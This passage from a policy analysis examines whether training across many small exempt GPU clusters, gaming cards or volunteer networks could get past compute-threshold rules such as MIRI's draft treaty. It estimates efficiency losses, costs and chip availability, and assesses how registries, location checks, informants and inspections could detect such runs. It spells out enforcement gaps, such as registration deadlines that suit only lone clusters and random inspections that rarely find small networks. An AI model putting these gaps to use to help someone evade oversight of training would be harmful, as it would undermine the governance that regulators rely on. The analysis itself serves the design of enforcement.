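Averaging causes trouble partly because DiLoCo's replicas average their results after applying AdamW, the rule they use for their local steps. AdamW adjusts for the size of the gradient, so its first step moves a parameter about the same distance whether the gradient is large or small. Suppose two replicas compute gradients of 3 and −1 for one parameter. Ordinary data parallelism averages them to 1, and AdamW takes a full step. In DiLoCo, the two replicas take full steps in opposite directions, which cancel out when averaged.

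*How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* points out that this mismatch can arise on the first step, before the replicas have drifted. Some of the other rules it tested for turning gradients into corrections reduced the damage, by up to 6 percentage points of loss compared with existing methods at 96 replicas. It also found that adding replicas did less damage as models and datasets grew.

Another cause is the small amount of text each replica sees. These experiments divide a fixed batch among all the replicas, so each replica computes its gradient from less text, which makes the gradient noisier. *High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (2026) similarly finds, in a simplified mathematical model, that adding replicas always helps if each keeps the same amount of text per step but adds noise if they share a fixed total.

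A large run may lose less efficiency than the table suggests. With 128 replicas, each copy of the 178-million-parameter model trained on about 4,100 tokens per step. DeepSeek-V3's batches held about 63 million tokens and would have to be split among about 15,000 replicas to give each one so few. If most of the loss comes from giving each replica too little text per step, a very large model might train on hundreds of replicas without losing much efficiency. Nobody has tested this, and the mismatch in AdamW would remain.

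Developers can also avoid much of the efficiency loss by communicating more. Cagnasso and colleagues simulated up to 128 replicas of a 134-million-parameter model with their method, SPICE. At 128 replicas, the loss was 1.9 per cent higher than in ordinary training, a gap that takes about one and a half times the compute to close. But each replica exchanged parameters with 64 others after every step. Each message held only 3 per cent of the parameters, but in total a replica sent twice as many numbers per step as the model has parameters. Uncompressed DiLoCo sends one full set every 30 steps. SPICE would therefore suit sites with good connections much better than scattered rooms with household internet connections.

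### An estimate for exempt clusters

Rahman combined results like these in a simulator, to estimate what a determined developer could do with clusters below MIRI's limit. He assumes connections of 100 megabits a second and up to two years of training. The simulator multiplies the compute that the chips perform by two factors:

- Local-equivalent compute = compute performed × efficiency factor
- Quality-adjusted compute = local-equivalent compute × model-size factor

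The efficiency factor is the product of factors for drift, compression and the number of replicas, with a fourth factor for splitting the model if several sites share one copy. The drift factor is 1 − α × log₁₀(local steps), where α is smaller for larger models. For a model with 250 billion parameters, α is about 0.05, so the drift factor at 50 local steps is about 0.91. The compression factor is 0.99. The number of replicas matters most, with a factor between 0.15 and 0.90.

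The model-size factor accounts for the efficiency lost to limited memory, compared with training a model of ideal size. If each site can hold only a small model, the developer has to spend the compute on more text instead of more parameters, and the gains from extra text diminish.

| Local-equivalent compute | Sites | Efficiency factor | Model-size factor | Quality-adjusted compute | Hardware cost |
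|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 2 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | $1.6 million |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 6.4 × 10²⁴ | $31 million |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 625 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | $441 million |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $3.8 billion |

At an efficiency factor of 0.37, training across 34 sites takes 2.7 times the compute that one cluster would need. Rahman estimates that it takes about three times the compute of centralised training, and Sevilla's rule gives about 2.0 times for the same number of sites. The two estimates are fairly close, and they differ partly because Rahman also counts drift and compression.

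Sevilla's and Rahman's estimates differ more at larger scales. At 625 sites, Sevilla's rule gives a 3.5-fold loss of efficiency and Rahman's efficiency factor gives a 6.6-fold loss. Rahman's figure rises to 4.3-fold at 34 sites and 20-fold at 625 when it includes the discount for a model that is too small. With no losses, a thousand exempt clusters could match the Grok 4 estimate in a year. They would need about four years by Sevilla's rule, and about twenty with the combined losses that Rahman estimates for 625 sites.

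The efficiency factor at 4,706 sites is 0.39, which is surprisingly higher than at 625 sites. With 4,706 sites, each pair shares one copy of the model, and the copies exchange updates much more often, but the drift formula is too weak to explain the size of the improvement. Elsewhere in the paper, adding a single local step at 34 sites lowers the efficiency from 0.370 to 0.364, many times more than the formula implies. The penalty for having many copies must therefore also depend on how often they exchange updates, but the paper gives no formula for this. The result for the largest network depends on this relationship, so it is hard to check from the paper alone.

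Slower connections also raise the cost. To reach 10²⁵ FLOP of local-equivalent compute, the simulated developer spends $13 million on hardware if each site has a gigabit connection, $31 million at 100 megabits a second, $119 million at 30 and $2.8 billion at 10. A slow connection adds to the cost even if the chips never sit idle, because the developer has to let the replicas train longer between synchronizations or split the model, and then needs more sites to make up for the lost efficiency.

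### Whether every threshold can be passed

Rahman concludes that distributed training can produce models above every existing or proposed compute threshold, and models as capable as those at the current frontier. The first claim is largely right if a threshold counts operations. Under a law that applies above 10²⁵ FLOP, all the operations in a run count, including those wasted by poor coordination. The 34-site network would perform about 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to get 10²⁵ FLOP of useful work, so it would cross the European threshold well before it finished.

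But thresholds are meant to catch capable models, and quality-adjusted compute is a better guide to capability. On that measure, the 34-site network falls about a third short of 10²⁵. The $3.8 billion network passes California's threshold of 10²⁶ before the discount for model size, but after it has 2.1 × 10²⁵, about a fifth of the threshold. That equals Epoch AI's estimate for the original 2023 GPT-4 and is about 4% of the estimate for Grok 4. With better algorithms, the same compute would produce a much better model today than in 2023, but frontier developers have those algorithms too.

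The returns also diminish quickly. Going from the 34-site network to the largest one multiplies the hardware cost by more than 120 but the quality-adjusted compute by only 3.3. A developer with $3.8 billion would have a strong reason to look for another way around the rule.

Rahman considers the model-size discount too harsh for moderate cases. Developers often make a model smaller than the ideal and train it on more text, because small models are cheaper to run. This argument is reasonable for the 34-site network, which trains on about seven times the ideal amount of text for its model, but much less convincing for the largest network, which trains on 51 times the ideal amount.

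Such a run might also run out of text. Rahman acknowledges that he assumes an unlimited supply, and writes that the largest runs would need tens of trillions of tokens. The figures in his table imply considerably more:

- Compute performed: 10²⁶ ÷ 0.39 ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP
- Text needed for the 180-billion-parameter model: 2.5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 180 billion) ≈ 235 trillion tokens

DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The developer could repeat the same text many times, but each repetition would teach the model less, and the simulator doesn't include that loss.

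More fundamentally, the estimates for the larger networks are uncertain because the simulator's main efficiency factors come from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 replicas. Rahman extends them to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many replicas. He describes these extrapolations as mostly pessimistic, and the evidence supports him at the lower end. His efficiency factor for two sites is 0.80, whereas Charles and colleagues found no loss with two replicas of a 10-billion-parameter model. At the upper end, the experiments with 64 and 128 replicas suggest that the loss might be greater than he assumes, unless very large models tolerate many replicas much better. The effect of splitting the model between sites is also uncertain, and more cautious assumptions about it would roughly halve the quality-adjusted compute of a 2,000-site network.

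Despite this uncertainty, two sites and $1.6 million of hardware are enough to pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, even after every discount for lost efficiency. Under ideal conditions, the ten exempt clusters could reach the limit in 73 days. The same useful work would take them about 115 days by Sevilla's rule, and about 200 if they were as inefficient as Rahman's network of 34. His claim is therefore strongest for the lowest threshold and weakest for the frontier.

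### Why a few large sites lose so little

A company with a few large data centres can avoid nearly all of these penalties. NVIDIA's two-site run lost less than 4 per cent of its speed. In Epoch AI's 23-site design, the replicas average their gradients after every step, so they never drift apart. The finished model should therefore be as good as one trained on a single campus, and the only loss is a little waiting time. Each site also has plenty of memory, so the developer can choose the best model size.

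The heavy losses come from having many small sites with slow connections. The size of an exemption therefore matters to regulators even if clusters can be joined. If the chips of a few large data centres were divided into clusters of 16, they would form many more replicas, each of which could hold only a fairly small model. The low limit can't stop aggregation, but it makes aggregation wasteful at large scale.

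### The extra penalty for gaming cards

Rahman's figures are for data-centre chips in clusters just below the limit. Home computers with gaming cards would lose more efficiency, but the evidence on how much more is patchy.

The worst problem with gaming cards is memory, because a large model has to be split between many of them. Under Rahman's more cautious assumptions, splitting a model into eight parts gives an efficiency of about 0.56, or a loss of about 8 per cent at each of the seven joins. One copy of Covenant-72B, split across 48 gaming cards with one part on each, would have 47 joins. At the same loss per join, only about 2 per cent of the compute would be useful. Pluralis's researchers would reject that figure, since they report training split models over slow connections with no loss of quality. But their models had at most a few billion parameters, so the real figure for a large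 model could lie almost anywhere between these extremes.

Gaming cards also use more electricity for the same work. NVIDIA rates its GeForce RTX 4090 at about 165 trillion 16-bit operations a second with a power limit of 450 watts, and the H100 at about 989 trillion with a limit of 700 watts. By these ratings, six RTX 4090s would match one H100 but could draw 2,700 watts, nearly four times as much. The gap in a real training run could be smaller or larger. For volunteers who pay household prices, the cost of the extra electricity would add up over months of training.

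Home computers also drop out far more often than data-centre chips. Rahman cites Meta's figures for training Llama 3.1, during which 16,384 H100s had 419 hardware failures in 54 days, or about one failure per chip every six years. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* simulated a system with one failure per chip every year and found that it still did useful work 88 per cent of the time. A home computer that its owner switches off every night drops out 365 times a year. Some of these interruptions would be predictable, and the software could plan around them, but the 88 per cent figure doesn't apply to a network of home computers.

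Ignoring late updates also helps when connections are slow. Cagnasso and colleagues slowed the links between two groups of machines to 100 megabits a second and let each replica continue after a fixed wait. Each replica received about 2.5 of the four updates it requested, on average, and the network kept 86 per cent of its normal speed. The test used eight cards in a single machine, and all of them stayed switched on.

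### An experiment that could settle the question

Sevilla and Rahman disagree mostly about how a large model behaves with many replicas. A large company could test this by simulating the replicas inside one data centre, as Cagnasso and colleagues did for small models. The test would train the same 10-billion-parameter model on the same 200 billion tokens with 1, 8, 32, 128 and 512 replicas, using compressed messages and at least 30 local steps. The run with one replica should use the same improved training rules as the others, so that nobody mistakes the effect of a better optimiser for a benefit of scattering the hardware. An uncompressed run with eight replicas would show how much of the efficiency loss comes from compression.

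Each run would take about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, so the five main runs would use roughly as much compute as INTELLECT-1. Tuning the settings would add to that. At around 32 replicas, the gap between the estimates of 2.0 and 2.7 times the compute amounts to a difference in loss of about 1.4 per cent. At around 600 replicas, the gap between the two estimates amounts to a difference of about 3 per cent. Charles and colleagues compared differences of a few tenths of a per cent, so either gap should be easy to see.

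Repeating the test with a model of about 70 billion parameters would show whether the penalty continues to shrink as models grow. Each run would take around 6 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly more than Covenant-72B used, and a company that already trains frontier models would probably have to do it. If 512 replicas of the larger model needed only two or three times as much compute as one replica, small exemptions would be a much more serious gap in a limit set at the frontier. If they needed ten times as much, the wasted compute would discourage most developers, though a limit as low as MIRI's would still need other protection.

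## How much exempt hardware could be brought together

A wasteful network can still train a large model if it has enough chips. The number of exempt holdings it needs depends on the size of the run, the time available and the efficiency factor:

- Holdings needed = training compute ÷ (one holding's compute per year × years × efficiency factor)

At the speed MIRI assumes, a full exempt holding of 16 H100-equivalents performs about 5 × 10²³ FLOP in a year. Without losses, a one-year run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need 20 holdings, and a run the size of Grok 4's would need 1,000. With an efficiency factor of 0.4, the numbers rise to 50 and 2,500.

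The efficiency factor falls as the network grows, so dividing by it once gives too few holdings. Under Sevilla's rule, a thousand sites would need 3.8 times the compute, which means 3,800 holdings. But a network of 3,800 holdings wastes a larger share of its compute than one of 1,000, so the requirement rises to about 5,000, and after a few more rounds of the calculation it settles at 5,300. The table gives the results for a one-year run at the 2025 price of $500,000 per holding.

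| Training compute | Holdings, no losses | Holdings, Sevilla's rule | H100s, Sevilla's rule | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI's ban) | 2 | 3 | 48 | $1.5 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (European threshold) | 20 | 42 | 670 | $21 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (Californian threshold) | 200 | 720 | 11,500 | $360 million |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4 estimate) | 1,000 | 5,300 | 85,000 | $2.7 billion |

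The figures in the bottom rows are probably too low, because experiments with 64 and 128 replicas lost more than Sevilla's rule predicts. Rahman's 20-fold loss at 625 sites, which includes the penalty for training too small a model, would put the Grok 4 figure at 20,000 holdings, or 320,000 chips worth $10 billion.

### AI chips and where they are

In December 2025, Sevilla of Epoch AI put the world's stock of AI chips at 15.7 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI later estimated in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that about 20 million had been sold by the end of 2025, with 12 to 16 million in operation and the rest awaiting installation. The stock had tripled in a year. Epoch AI expected it to grow two- to threefold in 2026, which would bring the total sold to 40 to 60 million by the end of the year.

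These figures are rough. They are based on Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database, where most of the 90 per cent ranges span a factor of about two. The database covers dedicated AI chips from five large designers. It leaves out gaming cards and doesn't subtract retired chips.

Still, the 85,000 H100s in the last row of the table are less than half of 1 per cent of 20 million. The world has more than enough AI chips for a large scattered run, so whether one is feasible depends on how many are in exempt holdings or could be moved into them.

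No reliable figure exists for the share in clusters of 16 or fewer, but data on owners sets a loose upper limit. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The other 29 per cent is nearly 6 million H100-equivalents, but it includes xAI, specialist cloud companies and Chinese firms, which also build large clusters. The rest is grouped as "Other", a category that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not fully break down.

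Data on sites doesn't settle the question either. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in September 2026 that 86 sites held about 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power. The database's *Methodology*, updated later, gives 46 per cent, with a range from 30 to 79. The remaining computing power can't be assumed to be in small holdings. Epoch AI says that data centres below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount, but these can be far above the exempt limit in MIRI's draft. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, so a 100-megawatt site could hold some 70,000, more than 4,000 times the limit. Scher and colleagues write that the vast majority of AI chips are in relatively few facilities.

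However, a tiny share would be enough to matter. If 1 per cent of the 20 million were in full exempt holdings, there would be 12,500 such holdings, more than twice as many as a Grok 4-sized run needs by Sevilla's rule. A tenth of 1 per cent would make 1,250 holdings, which could pass California's threshold in a year. But both cases assume that every owner joins the same run and stops using the chips for anything else, and most owners are presumably laboratories and small firms that bought the hardware because they needed it.

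### Gaming cards

The number of suitable gaming cards in use is much less certain. Total sales would overstate it, because many cards are too slow or have too little memory, and owners switch their cards off. The number a network would need is easier to work out.

At six RTX 4090 cards to one H100, a million cards would equal about 167,000 H100s, or more than 10,000 exempt holdings. A one-year run the size of Grok 4's would take:

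- 96,000 cards, if they ran day and night and lost nothing by being in different homes;
- 288,000 cards, if each ran for eight hours a day;
- 14 million cards, if only 2 per cent of that work were useful.

The 2 per cent figure is the pessimistic estimate for splitting Covenant-72B across 48 cards. It could be worse for a frontier model, which would need many more cards per copy, or far better if Pluralis's results hold for large models. The range is so wide that even an exact count of gaming cards would not show whether they could train a frontier model.

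Memory also affects how many cards one person could hold under MIRI's draft. Fifty-four gaming cards with 24 gigabytes each would exceed the 1,280-gigabyte limit in the draft's later version, although together they would be only about as fast as nine H100s. No one owns that many cards just to play games, but a former cryptocurrency miner might have them.

### Volunteers

To estimate how far a decentralised network could grow, Sevilla looked at two large existing networks. One was Folding@home, which reached a peak of 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. At that speed, it would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly what GPT-4 took to train.

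*GPT@home*, an article by Gensyn, a company that builds a decentralised training network, says that about 2 million volunteer devices produced this peak during the Covid pandemic. On MIRI's assumptions, only about 2,460 H100s would do as many operations per second. These chips would fill 154 exempt holdings and would have cost about $77 million in 2025.

Sevilla's comparison doesn't account for differences in arithmetic precision. Protein simulations mostly use 32-bit arithmetic, while AI training uses 16 or 8 bits, and modern gaming cards have special circuits that do the less precise arithmetic much faster. The average Folding@home device contributed about 1.2 trillion operations a second, less than 1 per cent of an RTX 4090's rated 16-bit speed. Two million owners of good gaming cards could therefore offer far more computing power for AI training than Folding@home ever had.

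On the other hand, a volunteer's computer can simulate its share of a protein's movements without waiting for the others, whereas computers training a model have to keep exchanging results. Sevilla's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP doesn't account for the loss this causes. If each of the 2 million devices trained its own copy of a model, then by his rule useful work would fall 17-fold to about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, barely above the threshold of MIRI's ban. This figure is only an illustration, since most home devices could not hold a copy of a large model.

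Gensyn notes that the 20,000 chips used for GPT-4 had nearly three times the peak speed of Folding@home. It argues that volunteer projects stay smaller than commercial ones because volunteers pay for the hardware and electricity themselves. Gensyn has a commercial interest in this argument, but the argument is sound. Many people joined Folding@home to help with research on a new virus, and a project to train a model that most governments had banned would probably attract fewer volunteers. Some of those who did join might want to spoil the result. Gensyn mentions that participants cheated even in SETI@home, which searched radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial life and paid them nothing.

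### A paid network

Sevilla's other comparison is with Bitcoin, whose equipment he values at about $30 billion. Miners compete by guessing the answers to a mathematical puzzle, and in late 2025 the network made about 943 quintillion guesses a second. IREN, a mining company, had told investors that it cost about $30 million to build the capacity for one quintillion guesses a second, including buildings and power supply. At that rate, the whole network's capacity would cost about $28 billion to build.

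Sevilla writes that, for AI, that sum would pay for a site of about one gigawatt, which could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The conversion from money to power is reasonable, since Epoch AI puts the typical cost of an AI data centre at $30 billion per gigawatt. But his training figure assumes one efficient site, whereas exempt holdings would be scattered. $30 billion would buy 60,000 of them at $500,000 each. After the losses that Sevilla's rule predicts, they would do about 10²⁷ FLOP of useful work in 100 days, which is a third of his figure but twice the Grok 4 estimate. This result requires the rule to hold for hundreds of times more replicas than the 128 at which it already failed in experiments.

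Mining machines can't train models, so the comparison is only about money. Bitcoin miners can profit because the software creates new coins for them and people buy those coins. A training network has to get its money from investors, token buyers or customers of the finished model. Investors would know that an illegal model would lose most of those customers.

The network would also have to compete for chips. Sevilla suggests that much of the world's AI hardware could be idle and available for long periods. That looks less likely after rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Owners could rent idle chips to ordinary customers, so a decentralised network would have to offer more. Competition would ease if a treaty reduced legal demand for training, although people would still want chips to run existing models.

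High payments would also make it harder to use only exempt hardware. They attract professionals, who build large sites because these are cheaper to run. Covenant-72B paid its contributors, and each of its machines was just above MIRI's limit. IREN is a publicly traded company with its own power infrastructure, not a hobbyist. A paid network could become very large without including most small exempt holdings.

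### One rich buyer

A single buyer avoids nearly all of these problems and doesn't need to earn anything from the model. At the lowest threshold, a small company or a wealthy individual could afford three holdings for $1.5 million, so a rule like MIRI's can't rely on the cost of chips to prevent violations.

Few besides governments and large companies could afford the $2.7 billion of chips needed for a run the size of Grok 4's, though for them the sum is not large. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI. If training were limited, the extra cost of using 5,300 small sites might seem worth paying, at least to a government that believed its rivals were cheating.

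Such a buyer would then have to obtain the chips outside official channels. Scher and colleagues write that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have probably been smuggled into China despite American export controls. Even the lower figure is more than the 85,000 needed under Sevilla's rule. This smuggling is good evidence that large numbers of chips can move outside official records. It is not direct evidence that one secret buyer could gather as many under a treaty that both governments enforced, because buying the chips in China was often legal and many separate firms there wanted them.

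The buyer's main difficulty is therefore housing and maintaining the hardware rather than buying it. Thousands of holdings need thousands of rooms with adequate power, and people to look after them. In a volunteer network, each participant already has a suitable room and does the maintenance.

### If the frontier stopped moving

Sevilla calculates that the largest decentralised training runs have grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier runs have recently grown about fivefold a year. If both rates continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year. A thousandfold gap would close in five years. Sevilla starts from a slightly larger gap and gets five and a half years.

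He doubts that decentralised training runs can keep growing at their current rate, and his figures support this more strongly than he suggests. He concludes from the Folding@home and Bitcoin comparisons that decentralised runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger, which he says would allow the current growth to continue for three to six years. But at 20-fold growth a year, they would become 50 times larger in 16 months and 5,000 times larger in less than three years. By the time they were 5,000 times larger, frontier runs would have grown almost a hundredfold and would still be about 20 times larger than the decentralised ones.

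The compute used in the best-documented recent runs has also grown much more slowly than 20-fold a year. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, which finished about 16 months earlier. That is just under fivefold a year, about the same rate as at the frontier. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but fields that start from tiny experiments often grow very fast at first, and their growth usually slows.

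This changes if a treaty stops the largest legal runs from growing. The next table shows how long decentralised runs would take to close a thousandfold gap.

| Growth of decentralised runs | Frontier grows fivefold a year | Frontier frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 20 times a year | 5 years | 2.3 years |
| 5 times a year | Never | 4.3 years |

Sevilla's reassuring forecast depends on the middle column. If the frontier stays where it is, even the slower rate would bring decentralised runs up to Grok 4's level in a little over four years. They would pass MIRI's limit, the 10²⁴ FLOP at which the ban begins, much sooner. Covenant-72B used nearly half that much, so at fivefold annual growth a successor would exceed it within six months.

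However, a treaty like MIRI's would also slow the decentralised runs, and perhaps stop them. Epoch AI finds that the world's AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and some of the growth in decentralised training must come from newer, faster chips. Under the draft, new chips would go into monitored facilities. The machines that trained Covenant-72B would have to move there too, and the ban on research into better algorithms would cover new ways of training across slow connections. An illegal project could grow only by finding more chips already outside the monitoring system.

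Past growth rates would then be a poor guide, and the size of the pool when the treaty took effect would matter more. The draft sets a 120-day deadline for registering covered clusters, but an appendix by Scher and colleagues sets out a slower schedule. They expect governments to register the largest clusters on the first day, those of about 100 chips by day 100 and those of about 16 only in the second year. Until then, anyone assembling a pool could use covered clusters that were not yet registered as well as exempt ones. Scher and colleagues also suggest that governments buy chips from their owners, including broken ones that someone might repair, which would shrink the pool further. Single chips would never have to be registered, so their number would fall only as governments bought them or they wore out.

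## Whether a concealed network of small sites would be found

Thousands of small sites leave traces, because someone has to buy the chips, pay for the rooms and employ people to maintain the machines. Authorities would have to find more of these traces themselves if the network were secret than if it were open.

An open network such as Covenant-72B advertises for contributors, so the difficulty is stopping it rather than finding it. Kryś and colleagues describe two places where a government could step in. In some networks all the updates pass through one server, and in others an organisation tells each machine what to do. A court could order the server's operator or the organisation to stop, but a true peer-to-peer network would have neither.

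Governments keep some control even after a model has spread. Running it for many users takes specialised chips, which are mostly in large data centres that officials can shut down. This control would weaken if developers learned to run large models on scattered machines too, which some are trying to do.

Against a company or state that trains in secret, the hard part is finding the sites.

### Why small clusters are harder to find

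The search in MIRI's draft agreement proceeds in stages, starting with the largest clusters. For each stage, Scher and colleagues rate the methods a government could use within its own borders. The table lists only the methods they call very useful.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Deadline | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP alone | Very useful methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days | Compulsory reporting, sales records, inspections, interviews, satellite images |
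| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days | Compulsory reporting, sales records, inspections, interviews |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days | Compulsory reporting, inspections, interviews, buy-backs, sting operations, black-market monitoring |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years | Compulsory reporting, buy-backs, sting operations, black-market monitoring |
| 1 | Never | 32 years | None |

Large sites are easier to find than small ones mainly because of their electricity use and heat. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 10,000 H100s draw about 14 megawatts. Such a site needs its own substation and gives off heat that satellites can detect. Sixteen H100s draw about 22 kilowatts, which is within the range of what an ordinary small business uses. Scher and colleagues also consider sales records less reliable domestically for clusters of 100 or fewer chips, presumably because small lots are easier to resell and harder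 to track.

For a holding of 16 chips, two of the four remaining methods, reporting and buy-backs, depend on the owner's cooperation. The other two, sting operations and black-market monitoring, can catch people buying or selling chips but are much less likely to find someone who already has them.

Another weakness of the deadlines is that they suit only clusters working alone. Each falls at about the time when a single cluster of that size could reach the banned level of training. Without losses, ten clusters of 100 chips working together could reach that level in 12 days, almost three months before the deadline for finding them. Ten clusters of 16 chips would need 73 days, and the authorities would have up to two years to find them.

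Scher and colleagues expect the search to account for most chips quickly and most clusters much later. They base this on a curve fitted to data about AI supercomputers, which implies a few enormous clusters and many small ones. The evidence for the large clusters is good because large data centres are hard to hide, but the number of clusters near the 16-chip limit is much less certain.

### Registries and location checks

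In his paper on distributed training, Rahman rates several ways to catch a developer who trains across small sites. He considers private actors and states separately and estimates the burden on everyone else.

| Measure | Against private actors | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
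| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Financial investigation | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated |

He judges that monitoring internet traffic would do little by itself against either kind of opponent. All these ratings are his judgement, supported by arguments and precedents. His simulator estimates what a secret network could train, not how likely investigators are to find it.

A registry records who owns each chip and when it changes hands, so it would show when chips were missing. How accurate it must be depends on the limit it helps enforce. If a registry missed one in a thousand of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, 20,000 would be unaccounted for. A single buyer who held them all would have too few for a one-year run the size of Grok 4's, which takes 85,000 by Sevilla's rule, but enough to pass California's threshold, which takes 11,500. Breaking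 MIRI's ban takes 48, and no registry covering this many chips could be accurate enough to rule out that many going missing.

Location checks would make the records harder to falsify. In the version that Rahman discusses, a server sends the chip a challenge, the chip answers with a cryptographic signature, and the server times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Timings from several servers narrow down the chip's location.

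Rahman writes that authorities could use such reports to track down the sites, and that they would be alerted if a large number of chips stopped reporting. The first claim is weaker, because timing can show that a chip has probably left the country but can't identify the room it is in. Officials would still need an address and someone to visit it. Timing also can't show whether chips in two towns are training the same model.

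Most chips in use have no such mechanism, and Rahman expects them to lack one for as long as they stay in service. NVIDIA has since begun to require something similar from some customers. In November 2026 it said that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the software already covered more than 100,000 chips, and NVIDIA also planned to visit customers. Those chips probably provide around 1 per cent of the world's AI computing power. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that the number of chips covered doesn't measure how well the system catches diversion, and that NVIDIA had not explained how it would verify locations during audits.

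American law may soon go further, because the Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. A House committee approved the act in March 2026, and by November the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that congressional leaders cleared it for the final version in early December, but Congress had not yet passed the defence bill. The act and NVIDIA's requirement are both meant to keep chips away from China, and neither would record chips that an American firm bought and spread over small sites in the United States.

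### More sites, more people who could talk

A small team can run one secure data centre. Rahman argues that hundreds of sites need many more people for buying, installation and repairs, and each of them might report the operation. If each person has the same chance p of reporting during the run, and n people make up their minds independently, the chance that at least one reports is:

- 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

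The next table applies this to the one-year runs estimated earlier with Sevilla's rule, with one person for each site.

| Training compute | Sites | If 1 person in 1,000 would report | If 1 in 100 would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI's ban) | 3 | 0.3% | 3% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (European threshold) | 42 | 4% | 34% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (Californian threshold) | 720 | 51% | Over 99.9% |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4 estimate) | 5,300 | 99.5% | Over 99.9% |

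Nobody knows the real value of p, and people don't decide independently whether to inform. Fear of punishment could keep a whole workforce quiet, and a scandal could make several people come forward at once. The number of people per site is also a guess. But for any small value of p, informants are a serious threat to a network of thousands of sites and a weak one to a network of three.

In April 2026, MIRI predicted that a concealed network would be discovered, but it was considering a network of tens of thousands of sites. The largest network in Rahman's full paper, published a month later, has 4,706 sites, and the one that passes MIRI's own limit has two.

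A developer couldn't greatly improve its odds of staying hidden by using fewer sites and training more slowly. If splitting the work loses no efficiency, one cluster running for two years does as much training as ten clusters running for 73 days, and both add up to two site-years. If the risk that someone reports the project grows with each person's time on it, the total risk is about the same either way. Rahman similarly notes that a shorter run gives investigators less time to catch it but needs more sites.

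The two MIRI documents disagree about who informants would expose, and there is little evidence for either set of ratings. Rahman rates informants highly against private actors but poorly against states, because one country's reward programme can't easily reach people who work on another government's secret project. Scher and colleagues call them only somewhat useful for finding clusters at home but very useful for checking on other countries, because informants can tell foreign inspectors things they wouldn't otherwise learn. Scher and colleagues also assume a world so worried about AI that people would see reporting as a duty.

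Rahman's evidence that rewarding informants works comes from finance. The American securities regulator pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalty, and the programme has recovered billions of dollars. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would reward informants in the same way for reporting illegal chip exports. The Senate passed the bill in May 2026 and sent it to the House. According to Mangalorean.com's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* (2026), the bill would require officials to open an investigation within 60 days of receiving a credible report.

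The size of the fine limits any reward tied to it. California's law on frontier models allows penalties of up to $1 million, so an informant on the same terms would receive at most $300,000 for exposing a run that might have cost hundreds of millions. The export bill also wouldn't reward reports of secret training on legally bought chips. Rahman proposes a parallel programme to cover such reports.

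A separate bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect employees and contractors of AI companies from retaliation for reporting security weaknesses, breaches of federal law or serious dangers. It was still pending in November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Its sponsor had tried to speed it through the Senate in September.

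### Inspections and financial records

A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a site that officials suspect. Rahman cites nuclear arms control as a precedent. He says the United States and Russia inspected each other's facilities 18 times a year from 2011 to 2022. But nuclear inspectors had a short list of bases, while small clusters could be almost anywhere.

If exempt holdings contained 1 per cent of all AI chips, there would be 12,500 of them. Inspectors who visited 18 at random would have about a 66 per cent chance of reaching at least one site in a network of 720, a 6 per cent chance with a network of 42 and a 0.4 per cent chance with a network of three. They would also need a list of exempt holdings, which MIRI's draft doesn't create, and would have to recognise that a site was part of a network. Random visits are a poor way to find networks with few sites. Inspections are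 more useful for following up a tip or a gap in the sales records.

Finding one site may not stop the training, even if it leads inspectors to others, because a run can survive the loss of some machines. Rahman therefore recommends that inspectors visit all the suspected sites at the same time.

Investigators could also trace the payments. Rahman thinks private purchases on the scale of his larger networks, from $441 million to several billion dollars, would be easy to detect in a market economy. He points out that anti-money-laundering investigators can already detect customers who split up their payments.

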